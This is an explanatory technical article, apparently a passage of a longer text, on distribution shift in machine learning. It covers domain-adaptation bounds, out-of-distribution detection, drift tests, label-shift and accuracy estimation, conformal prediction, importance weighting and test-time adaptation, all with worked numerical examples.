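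Suppose a clinic diagnoses a disease when a blood reading is above a cut-off, and H contains every possible cut-off. Training readings are spread evenly from 0 to 60 and deployment readings from 40 to 100. The correct cut-off in training is 50, but the model learned 53. It is wrong for readings between 50 and 53, which make up 3/60 = 5% of the training data.

To find the divergence, consider the cut-offs 0 and 40. They disagree on every reading between 0 and 40, which covers 67% of training readings and no deployment readings. No other pair gives a larger difference, so ½ d(P, Q) is 67%. The correct cut-off in deployment could still be 50, or it could be 60 because the clinic uses a different machine:

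| Correct cut-off in deployment | Training error | ½ d(P, Q) | λ | Limit on deployment error | Actual deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 67% | 0% | 72% | 5% |
| 60 | 5% | 67% | 17% | 88% | 12% |

In the second row, any cut-off between 50 and 60 has a combined error of 10/60 ≈ 17%, and no cut-off does better.

### Why the limit is rarely useful

The limit in the example is far above the actual error because the divergence is based on the worst pair of models, even if their cut-offs are ones nobody would use. The problem gets worse with more flexible models. A neural network that can recognise the hospital from an X-ray could label every picture from one hospital healthy and every picture from the other sick. It would disagree with a model that labels everyone healthy on every picture from the second hospital and none from the first. If P and Q are the two hospitals, ½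 d(P, Q) is then 100%, and the formula doesn't rule out any error rate, even if the differences between machines don't affect the real classifier.

Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs, which is an advantage over simpler measures of distance. But a finite sample adds another term,

4 · √[ (2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ]

where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, 1 − δ is the probability that the limit holds and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the models are. For v = 1,000, a million inputs and δ = 5%, this term alone is about 68 percentage points. Large neural networks generally have a much higher VC dimension.

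The term λ is even harder to estimate, because it includes an error on Q. In the blood test example, the unlabelled readings are the same in both rows, so the clinic could not use them to tell whether λ was 0% or 17%. It would need some correct diagnoses from deployment, but with enough of those it could measure the model's error directly and would not need the limit. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small in the cases they want to solve, which is reasonable if people in both places would give the same input the same label.

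The formula is more useful as a list of possible causes of failure. A storm stronger than any in the training data falls under the divergence term, whereas a change in what people mean when they search for flu falls under λ.

### The eight cases compared

The table compares the cases by what changed and why nobody noticed sooner. "Usual score" means accuracy on held-out data or the score on the standard benchmark for that kind of model.

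| Case | What changed | Similar inputs in training? | Did the usual score reveal the failure? | What caused the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers on new photographs | More doubtful photographs, or unusual backgrounds and angles | Many for ImageNet-V2, fewer for ObjectNet | No, though it often ranked classifiers correctly | The people who took and selected the photographs |
| Sepsis alarm and X-ray classifiers | Patients, equipment, definition of disease, stage of treatment | Mostly | No | Hospitals, clinicians and COVID-19 |
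| Google Flu Trends and Zillow Offers | What a search indicated; which homes the company bought | Mostly | No, but flu reports and resale prices did later | Searchers, the news and Google; home owners and Zillow's offers |
| AI weather models | Strength of storms and size of records | None for the cyclones that researchers removed; often elsewhere for local records | No, because global averages hide rare events | The weather |
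| Language models with new users | Topics, habits, language and wording | Partly | No | Users |
| Language models on unfamiliar facts and problems | The fact or combination of steps required | Similar wording, but not the fact or combination | Often not, because most benchmarks reward guessing | Users' questions and developers' choice of training data |
| Models that take their own outputs as inputs | Situations that follow the model's mistakes | Few | Not if the test uses recorded sequences | The model |
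| Safety training for chat | Tools, and tasks that the model carries out alone | Chats, but few agent tasks | No, because the chat results looked good | Developers who gave the models tools |

The entries in the fourth column are so similar partly because of selection. If an ordinary test reveals a failure, developers usually fix it before release, so it never becomes a well-known case.

Organisations caused several of the changes in the last column themselves, so the column does not divide neatly into the world, the users and the model. Google redesigned its search page, and AI companies gave chat models tools. The companies knew about these changes in advance, unlike a pandemic or a record storm, and could have tested for them. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) also describes an "equilibrium shift", in which the distribution results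 from many people responding to one another. Zillow's purchases resemble this, since they depended on both its offers and the owners' replies.

### How different kinds of model fail

A classifier has to choose from its list of classes, and its confidence does not show whether any of them fits. Most neural classifiers compute a score s for each class and turn the scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(s) by the sum of exp(s) over all classes. As Zhao points out, these probabilities only compare the known classes. If a classifier with only the classes "cat" and "dog" gives a photograph scores of 3 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 98%. A photograph of a fox that scores −7 for "cat" and −11 for "dog" gets the same 98%, although both scores are very low.

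A forecasting model can output any number, so its errors depend more on its form and its training loss. The AI weather models tended not to forecast far beyond the extremes in their training data. Google Flu Trends used a fixed coefficient, so its estimates kept rising when searches surged, and it overshot.

The harm from a forecasting error also depends on the decision based on the forecast. Cheng and colleagues describe a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand. If each missed sale costs b and each unsold item costs h, the best order is the quantity that demand stays below with probability b / (b + h). Suppose b = $3, h = $1 and past demand was spread evenly between 50 and 150 items, so the shop orders 125. If demand rises by 50 and the shop does not adjust, its expected cost is $87.50, compared with $37.50 for the best order. If demand instead falls by 50, the cost is $75, so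 the shop loses less from a shift of the same size.

A text generator produces plausible text whether or not it has the relevant facts, and then continues from that text. Its errors are harder to notice than an image classifier's wrong label, which a person can check against the photograph.

Training can also make a generator's outputs drift away from the data that developers used to judge them. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to earn a high reward r, with a penalty of strength β for departing from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

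old probability × exp(r / β)

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers contain needless detail, and the reward model scores them 2 points higher than other answers because people had often preferred detailed ones. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies their weight by e⁴ ≈ 55, and their share rises to 0.05 × 55 / (0.05 × 55 + 0.95) ≈ 74%. The reward model now mostly scores a kind of answer that was rare when people made their choices. Zhao adds that users adjust their prompts to a chatbot's answers, so Q can keep changing after release.

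### Failures that do not fit

Several results count against attributing all eight failures to inputs that the training data did not cover.

Some of the apparent failures came from measurement. Biased matching of photographs accounts for most of the drop on ImageNet-V2, and the AI weather models' disadvantage on heat records did not hold up when researchers compared whole ensembles. The sepsis alarm's accuracy depended heavily on how researchers defined sepsis and which scores they counted. Faulty translations caused about a third of the agents' losses in other languages. Zhao treats the scoring rule of a language-model benchmark as part of its distribution, so changing the rule also counts as a mismatch. This is consistent, but it can obscure the fact that retraining a model will not fix a faulty test.

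Other failures occur even if P and Q are identical. Language models invent birthdays because their training data lacks the necessary information, while some weather models fail to predict record-breaking events because their loss function is squared error.

In other cases, the training data covered the inputs well, but the correct answers for those inputs changed. Google had plenty of data on flu searches, but even ten times as much from before it changed its search page would not have shown what a search indicated about flu afterward. For cyclones, more data did help, even from a different ocean, because the physics was the same.

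## Detecting a mismatch

A developer who suspects a mismatch can check whether a particular input is unusual, whether the stream of inputs has changed, or whether the model has become less accurate. These do not always happen together. A photograph of a fox is unusual for a classifier of cats and dogs even if all the other photographs are ordinary. During an epidemic, more X-rays show pneumonia, although each X-ray may look ordinary. A language model trained before Lionel Messi changed clubs may name his old club when asked where he plays, even though users ask the same question as before.

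A single input can be unusual in two senses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes inputs that a model has not learned to handle from inputs outside the conditions engineers designed the system for. For a self-driving car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside those conditions. A rare European sign is within them, but the training data may contain too few examples for the model to learn it.

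### Three scores for a single input

Most detectors for classifiers compute a score that should be high for familiar inputs, and flag any input that scores below a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report how many foreign inputs pass too. They also report the AUC, the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random foreign one.

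The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the classifier gives to its top class:

MSP(x) = max exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the raw score for class k. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that it is a poor measure of confidence but still a useful detector. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average probability of 91%. It usually gave real digits even more, so the AUC was 0.90. Inputs closer to the training data were harder to detect. For a program that had learned to label parts of speech from newspaper text, the AUC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blogs, which are written more like newspapers.

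Because softmax ignores the overall level of the raw scores, MSP cannot separate the earlier cat (3 and −1) from the fox (−7 and −11). Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the level by using the energy:

E(x) = −ln Σ exp(zₖ)

The energy is about −3 for the cat and 7 for the fox, so a detector that flags high energies can tell them apart. The two scores are related by

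ln MSP(x) = max zₖ + E(x)

Familiar inputs tend to have a higher top score and a lower energy, and these two differences partly cancel when added. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that using energy instead of MSP reduced the share of foreign images accepted as familiar from 51% to 33%, averaged over six datasets. The average AUC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, and AUC fell on two of the six datasets.

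Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. This often seems to happen, but the training loss does not require it. Adding 10 to every raw score for an input lowers its energy by 10 but leaves its probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Another weakness, according to *TriScore* (2026), is that some classes get higher raw scores than others regardless of the input. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average score before computing the energy.

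The third score uses the classifier's features, the numbers in the last layer before the class scores. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and one covariance matrix S for how features vary around these averages. The score is

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

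where f(x) is the list of features for input x. This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. It counts a deviation more heavily in a direction where the training data vary little. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that is 2 units from the class average in the first feature has a squared distance of (2 / 2)² = 1. If it is 2 units away in the second feature instead, the squared distance is (2 / 0.5)² = 16.

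Lee and colleagues justify the score by noting that Bayes' rule gives the softmax formula if the features of each class follow a normal distribution and all classes have the same covariance. Other distributions also lead to this formula, so a softmax classifier's features need not be normal, and the score works only as well as the normal distribution fits them. In one test, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the foreign ones, the distance alone detected 55% of the house numbers, compared with 32% for MSP. Slightly altering each input and combining several layers of the network raised this to 96%, so most of the improvement came from these additions.

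### Foreign images with a higher likelihood

A classifier learns P(y | x), but a generative model can learn P(x) itself. A low value of P(x) seems the obvious sign of an unusual input. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, an image generator that can calculate exact likelihoods, and measured the likelihoods in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image:

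| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A small colour image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so the difference of 1.08 bits per number in the first row adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model showed the same effect. It went in only one direction, because a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. Such models also do not generate the out-of-distribution images to which they assign such high likelihoods.

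The explanation starts with the difference between density and probability. For example, a model might treat the 3,072 numbers as independent, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density of an image is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. This sum is about 3,072 for a typical training image, but about 768 for foreign images with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their log density is higher by (3,072 − 768) / 2 = 1,152. The model would still almost never generate such an image, because nearly all the values would have to be small at once. The region containing these images has a high density but is so small that it contains almost no probability. Nalisnick and colleagues likewise attribute the effect to the mean and variance of the data and the curvature of the model's density.

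Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, apply this idea to foreign images that are simpler than the training images, meaning they vary in fewer directions. Their detector accepts an image only if the model gives it a high likelihood and also allows nearby images to vary in many directions. It matched or beat other detectors based on the same models. Researchers still disagree about the cause of the paradox. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) proposes that an image's complexity controls its likelihood. *Resultant* (2024) objects that complexity cannot explain cases where familiar and foreign images are about equally complex, and calls the problem unresolved.

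Even a perfect model of P(x) would not be a perfect detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which familiar values are normally distributed with mean 0 and foreign values with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that flags values with low P(x) treats −2 and 2 alike, although 2 is much more likely to be foreign. Its AUC is about 0.86, compared with 0.92 for a detector that flags high values. The best detector uses the ratio P(x | foreign) / P(x), but a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator.

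### Recent results and a critique

Li and colleagues raise a similar objection to scores taken from classifiers, which is that they don't directly measure whether an input comes from another distribution. MSP and energy depend on how strongly the classifier favours its known classes, and the Mahalanobis distance depends on how far the input's features are from those in training.

A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is foreign, because predictions on familiar inputs can be uncertain too. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label would be right and no single class gets a high probability. The AUC for telling these photographs from foreign ones was only about 0.6. Classifiers can also make confident predictions on foreign inputs. On pictures of striped textures, every score based on class probabilities or raw class scores did about as well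 as guessing. Scores based on a classifier's features can also fail. A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, because its training had not required it to distinguish them, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.54.

Li and colleagues tested 14 models with ImageNet as the familiar data. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, MSP, energy and similar scores also accepted more than 60% of foreign images on average. Suppose a service with such a detector receives 10,000 images a day, 10 of them foreign. If the detector flags 4 of the foreign images and about 500 familiar ones, fewer than 1% of the images it flags are foreign.

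Larger models detect foreign images better, but the improvement with size is slow. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from images labelled as familiar or foreign, though a real detector would not have these labels. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUC was more than 5 points below perfect on the hardest foreign set. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might separate more of the images.

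Adding an "other" class to the classifier helps only if its examples resemble the inputs from outside the known classes that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples. It put bottles and cans in the "other" class but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

The critique is convincing for new classes, but failing to detect foreign inputs is not always harmful. In one language test, a model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the detector accepted more than 95% of the foreign examples as familiar. Those examples came from SNLI, which poses the same task with sentences from a different source, so the model may have answered many of them correctly. The ratio that Li and colleagues would prefer to estimate also requires an assumption about which foreign inputs will arrive, and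 they admit that the assumption is often unrealistic.

### Comparing batches of inputs

The mix of inputs can change even when a detector that checks each input separately flags none of them. A two-sample test compares a batch of old inputs with a batch of new ones and calculates how often a difference at least as large would arise by chance if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice when the input is a single number, such as a patient's temperature. It compares the share of each batch that lies below each possible value and takes the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 inputs in each batch, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level.

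An image consists of thousands of numbers, and testing each one separately would produce many false alarms. The Bonferroni correction limits these by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, each must be significant at 0.5%, which raises the required gap to about 8 points. With thousands of tests, detecting a mismatch takes much larger gaps or batches. Tamang and colleagues say that researchers have not yet established a best practice for such high-dimensional data.

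In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) compared several detection methods that first reduce each image to a short list of numbers. They altered batches of images in known ways, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing most of one class. The best method overall ran an ordinary classifier on the unaltered and altered batches, then applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the probabilities for each class, with the Bonferroni correction. The idea came from work on label shift, but the method also detected other kinds of change. It can miss changes that don't affect the classifier's outputs.

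A second approach is to train a new classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the two distributions are the same, its accuracy on held-back inputs should be about 50%. With 1,000 held-back inputs, half old and half new, chance would usually produce an accuracy between 47% and 53%, so a score of 54% suggests a real difference. With a million, 50.2% would be enough. A large service can therefore find a statistically significant difference almost every day, so it also needs to measure how large the difference is. MAUVE is one such measure for text.

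### Estimating how common each class has become

Under label shift, a developer can go further and estimate the new class frequencies without any new labels. If π is the unknown prevalence in the screening example, the classifier flags 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so the flagged share is

0.90 · π + 0.10 · (1 − π)

If the classifier flags 14% of people in deployment, then π = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%, which is the true figure. With more classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per class. The developer uses held-back training data to measure how often the classifier mistakes each class for each of the others, then solves for the class frequencies that would produce the mix of predictions in deployment.

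The prevalence estimate is less precise than the flagged share. With 1,000 people, the sampling error on the 14% is about ±2.2 points, and dividing by 0.80 raises it to ±2.7 points. A classifier that flagged 60% of the sick and 40% of the healthy would have a divisor of only 0.20, so the same sampling error would grow to ±11 points.

*Dive into Deep Learning* lists three conditions: the classifier must be reasonably accurate, deployment must not bring new classes, and the inputs typical of each class must stay the same. *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2026) points out that the second often fails for text, because people always find new topics to discuss. The third condition is the strongest. Suppose the screening programme reaches people with early disease, and the classifier flags only 50% of them. At a true prevalence of 10%, it flags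 0.5 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 14% of people, but the formula still gives a prevalence of 5%. The error is sometimes visible, because a flagged share below 10% would imply a negative prevalence.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a classifier is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, but a mismatch can destroy calibration. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, which does not require the stated probabilities to be right:

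1. On labelled held-back data from P, measure the classifier's accuracy.
2. Choose the threshold so that the share of those examples with a confidence above it equals this accuracy.
3. In deployment, take the share of inputs above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy.

Suppose the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 held-back examples correctly, and 900 of the 1,000 have a confidence above 0.7. If only 780 of 1,000 deployment inputs exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The method assumes that the share of confident predictions keeps matching the share of correct ones. It fails when the classifier is confidently wrong, as with a fox that gets a 98% probability of being a cat. It would not detect swapped labels either. Garg and colleagues prove that every method of this kind depends on some assumption about the shift. Even a correct estimate of accuracy would not reveal the false alarms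 in the screening example.

Baek and colleagues' *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses several models instead of one. When accuracy on old and new data follows a straight line across models, they found that agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels. Suppose one pair agrees on 84% of the old inputs and 69% of the new ones, and another pair on 97.7% and 93.3%. On the probit scale these are the points (1, 0.5) and (2, 1.5), so the line is

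new = old − 0.5

A model with 93.3% accuracy on the old data (1.5 on the probit scale) should then have 84% accuracy on the new data (1.0 on the probit scale).

This method fails when the models' accuracies do not fall along a line, as in the tests on tissue images from a new hospital. The agreement points may also be scattered in that case, which at least serves as a warning. The method also fails when the models make the same mistakes, as Sun and colleagues' weather models did with Hurricane Lee.

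### Disagreement between sampled answers

A chatbot can phrase one answer in many ways, so the probability of its exact words says little about whether it is sure of the content. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures disagreement in meaning. The chatbot answers the same question several times. A language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p(C) is the share of answers in group C, the semantic entropy is

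−Σ p(C) · ln p(C)

Ten differently worded answers that all place the Eiffel Tower in Paris form one group, so the entropy is 0. Treating each wording as a separate group would give ln 10 ≈ 2.3, which would suggest great uncertainty. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai form three groups, with an entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

When a model makes the same error consistently, its answers show no such disagreement. A chatbot that always answers that Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain has an entropy of 0, and so does one that always repeats a falsehood it learned from its training text. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Entropy can also be high without any error, as when a model is asked to name any prime number and has endless correct answers to choose from. The method also has to generate and compare several answers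 per question, which takes a lot of computation for a busy service.

### Forecasting models

Most forecasting models output a number rather than class scores, so MSP and energy do not apply to them. The Mahalanobis distance can still compare their inputs or features with those in training. Two-sample tests also work, but comparing January with the previous summer will raise an alarm every year, so it is better to compare January with earlier Januaries. Consecutive measurements also resemble each other, so a test that treats 1,000 hourly readings as independent will overstate the significance of a difference.

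The main advantage of forecasting is that the true value usually arrives later, so a developer can measure the errors directly. One simple tool is the cumulative sum chart, which engineers use in quality control:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + error − k)

Here k is an error small enough to tolerate, and the chart raises an alarm when S passes a limit. If a flu model overestimates by 1 percentage point every week and k is 0.5, S reaches 3 after six weeks. Random errors in both directions mostly cancel, while a steady bias adds up. Such a chart would probably have exposed Google Flu Trends' overestimates early in their two-year run. But a company like Zillow may learn a home's resale price only after it has bought thousands more homes.

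Another check for an ensemble is to count how often the outcome is higher than every forecast. If 50 forecasts and the outcome all come from the same distribution, this should happen about once in 51 times. If it happens much more often over many ordinary days, the ensemble is too narrow or too low.

### False alarms and missed drift

Tests on inputs raise alarms about changes that do not matter. Rabanser and colleagues' method found a shift between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which classifiers do very well. Many of the most unusual images were sixes, written slightly differently in the two sets. Even if nothing changed, a daily test at the 5% level would give about 18 false alarms a year. Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan how to respond to an alert, including how to assess its impact.

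Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real shifts. No threshold on the inputs can catch pure concept drift, in which the correct answers change but the inputs don't. The model's outputs, its confidence and its agreement with other models don't change either, so detecting the drift requires correct answers to compare with the outputs. For a classifier, somebody usually has to supply these answers, but a modest number is enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. With 200 randomly chosen cases, an accuracy of 90% has a sampling error of about ±4 points, so a fall to 80% would be detectable.

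The right balance between false alarms and missed changes depends on how much harm each would do. For a photo-sorting app, checking a few hundred labels now and then may be enough, and an alarm for every unusual picture would annoy people. A hospital has more reason to accept false alarms. In both cases, developers should label some cases on a regular schedule, because alarms that monitor only the inputs will miss changes that don't affect them.

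## Mitigating a mismatch

A developer's options for mitigating a mismatch depend mostly on the data available from deployment. If the data includes labelled examples, the developer can train on them directly. With only unlabelled inputs, the developer can correct for changes in the inputs, but must assume something about how the correct outputs relate to them. Without any data from deployment, the developer has to guess which changes are likely and train a model that withstands them.

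### Fine-tuning on labelled deployment data

Labelled deployment data can help with every kind of mismatch, including concept drift. ARGO's weekly refitting and the local retraining of the sepsis alarm both rely on such data. For slow changes, such as wear on a traffic camera's lens, Dive into Deep Learning recommends keeping the existing weights and training for a few steps on new data. If the task itself changes suddenly, say from sorting cats and dogs to sorting white and black animals, the book says there is little alternative to collecting new labels and training from scratch.

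Fine-tuning can also make a model less robust. A broadly pretrained classifier works on many kinds of photograph, but the fine-tuning loss counts only errors on the new, narrower set, so it doesn't penalise lower accuracy on other photographs. If a park fine-tunes such a classifier on its own winter pictures, in which deer usually stand in snow, the classifier may start to rely on the snow and recognise fewer deer in summer than it did before.

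WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2022, averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − a) · θ_before + a · θ_after

Here θ stands for all the network's weights and a is a number between 0 and 1, often ½. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original.

A linear model shows why averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning can help, because averaging its weights also averages its scores. Suppose a positive score means "deer". A deer in snow scores −1 before fine-tuning and 3 after, while a deer in summer scores 3 before and −1 after. Each model gets one picture wrong, but the averaged model gives both a score of 1 and gets both right. This works because, for each picture, the score from the correct model is further from zero than the score from the wrong one. If the scores were −3 and 1 instead, the average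 would be −1 and the averaged model would miss the deer.

A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, and averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a useless network. Averaging tends to work after fine-tuning because both models share a starting point and remain fairly close to it. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaged CLIP models did better than ordinarily fine-tuned ones on shifted versions of ImageNet, with little or no loss on ImageNet itself.

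### Prediction intervals that respond to misses

Forecasters often learn the actual outcome soon after each forecast. They can use these outcomes to refit the model and to keep its stated uncertainty accurate. Conformal prediction uses past errors to turn a forecast into an interval. If 90% of past errors were smaller than 164 megawatts, the interval is the forecast ± 164 megawatts, and about 10% of outcomes should fall outside it. When the errors grow, more than 10% of outcomes fall outside the interval.

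Adaptive conformal inference, a method that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, changes the miss rate it aims for after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − missₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the rate used for the interval at step t, and γ sets how quickly αₜ adapts. The value of missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next interval, and a hit narrows it slightly.

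Take α = 10%, γ = 0.05 and past errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts. A cold spell begins, and the first two forecasts miss:

| Step | Rate used, αₜ | Interval | Outcome | Next rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | ± 164 | Miss | 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 5.5% |
| 2 | 5.5% | ± 192 | Miss | 0.055 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.0% | ± 258 | Hit | 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.5% |

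The fourth interval is then ± 243.

Adding up the updates over T steps gives

share of misses = α + (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / (γT), with t = T

If the rate falls to zero or below, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so the rate rises. If the rate reaches 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. The rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. After 1,000 steps in this example, the share of misses is within 1.9 percentage points of 10%, however the data shift.

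This guarantee covers only the average over time. A method that gave an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would satisfy a 90% guarantee. Real intervals could still miss on most extreme days, as long as they missed rarely enough on quiet ones. The method also needs outcomes soon after each forecast, so it would have helped Google Flu Trends more than Zillow. It doesn't improve the forecast itself.

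### Reweighting the training data

With only unlabelled inputs from deployment, a developer can try importance weighting. It starts from the error in deployment and multiplies and divides each term by P(x, y):

Err(Q) = Σ Q(x, y) · L(f(x), y) = Σ P(x, y) · w(x, y) · L(f(x), y), where w(x, y) = Q(x, y) / P(x, y)

The last sum is an average over the training distribution, so the developer can estimate the deployment loss from training examples by multiplying each one's loss by w. Under covariate shift, P(y | x) cancels and the weight is Q(x) / P(x), which the developer can estimate without labels. Under label shift, the weight is Q(y) / P(y), which the developer can estimate from how often the classifier predicts each class in deployment.

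In the earlier example, 5% of the test photographs were taken at night, compared with half of those in deployment. Daytime photographs get a weight of 0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53 and night-time photographs get a weight of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. The weighted error is 0.95 × 0.53 × 2% + 0.05 × 10 × 30% ≈ 16%, the true error rate in deployment.

For inputs as complex as photographs, nobody knows Q(x) or P(x), but their ratio is easier to estimate. *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests training a second classifier on equal numbers of old and new inputs to tell them apart. If this classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, its weight is p / (1 − p), so an input with p = 80% gets a weight of 4. The textbook also recommends capping the weights, which biases the estimate a little but keeps a few examples from dominating the training.

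Uneven weights also waste data. If every loss has the same variance σ², the weighted average has a variance of σ² · Σw² / (Σw)², while a plain average of n examples has σ² / n. The weighted sample is therefore worth

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

unweighted examples. In the screening example, 500 sick people have a weight of 0.1 and 500 healthy people have a weight of 1.9. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 5 + 1,805 = 1,810, so the 1,000 cases carry the information of 1,000² / 1,810 ≈ 552. For 1,000 photographs in the night-time example, the figure is only 190.

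Weighting fails altogether outside the training support, where the weight would have to be infinite. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on other images from the engine but failed disastrously in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture. Reweighting the training images could not have fixed this, because none of them showed a real roadside.

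### Why the weights fade in large networks

Large neural networks can often fit every training example, in which case importance weights may have almost no effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 17 different weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights made a clear difference early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks labelled about as many images "dog" as unweighted ones did.

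A one-dimensional example shows the reason. Suppose all cats lie at −1 and all dogs at +1, and the network's score for "dog" is k · (x − b), where b is the boundary between the classes. With a weight of w on dogs, the loss is approximately

w · e^(−k(1 − b)) + e^(−k(1 + b))

For a given k, the loss is lowest at b = −ln w / (2k). With w = 256, the boundary is at −0.55 for k = 5, at −0.055 for k = 50 and at −0.0055 for k = 500. Once the network separates the classes, it can keep lowering its loss by making k larger, so the boundary moves back toward the middle, where it would have been without weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains the effect formally.

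A penalty on large network weights keeps k small and restores some of the influence of the importance weights. But the size of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty, which is unrelated to P and Q. Early stopping has a similar drawback. Byrd and Lipton found that discarding examples of one class did change the predictions, so they suggest doing this as an alternative for large datasets.

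Despite their result, weighting may still help some networks. BERT, which developers usually fine-tune for three or four passes over the training data, took more than 100 passes to settle under the more extreme weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also describes attempts to learn the weights along with the network. Under label shift, developers can more simply leave the network unchanged and correct its output probabilities afterwards, as in the screening example. This works if the probabilities were calibrated on the training distribution.

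### Adapting to unlabelled inputs during use

Test-time adaptation changes the model while it is in use. One common version, entropy minimisation, adjusts some of the network's weights on each batch of new inputs to reduce the average entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ p(y) · ln p(y). With two classes, entropy falls from 0.67 for a 60–40 prediction to 0.33 for 90–10 and 0 for complete certainty. Tent, a well-known method from 2021, adjusts only the numbers that rescale and shift the network's internal features.

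The idea is that a classifier is usually confident when it is right. Fog may weaken all the features of a photograph, so that predictions that were 95–5 become 60–40 but still favour the correct class. Making them confident again counteracts the fog's effect.

However, the entropy does not depend on the correct answers, so a model that labels every input "cat" with complete certainty also has an entropy of zero. Adaptation can end in this state, which researchers call collapse. If the model gives a wrong label a probability of 60%, the method pushes it towards 100%, and the changed weights make the same error more likely on the next batch. The risk of collapse is greater with small batches, large adjustments and long runs, and when a batch contains mostly one class, such as a night of camera-trap pictures that all show deer.

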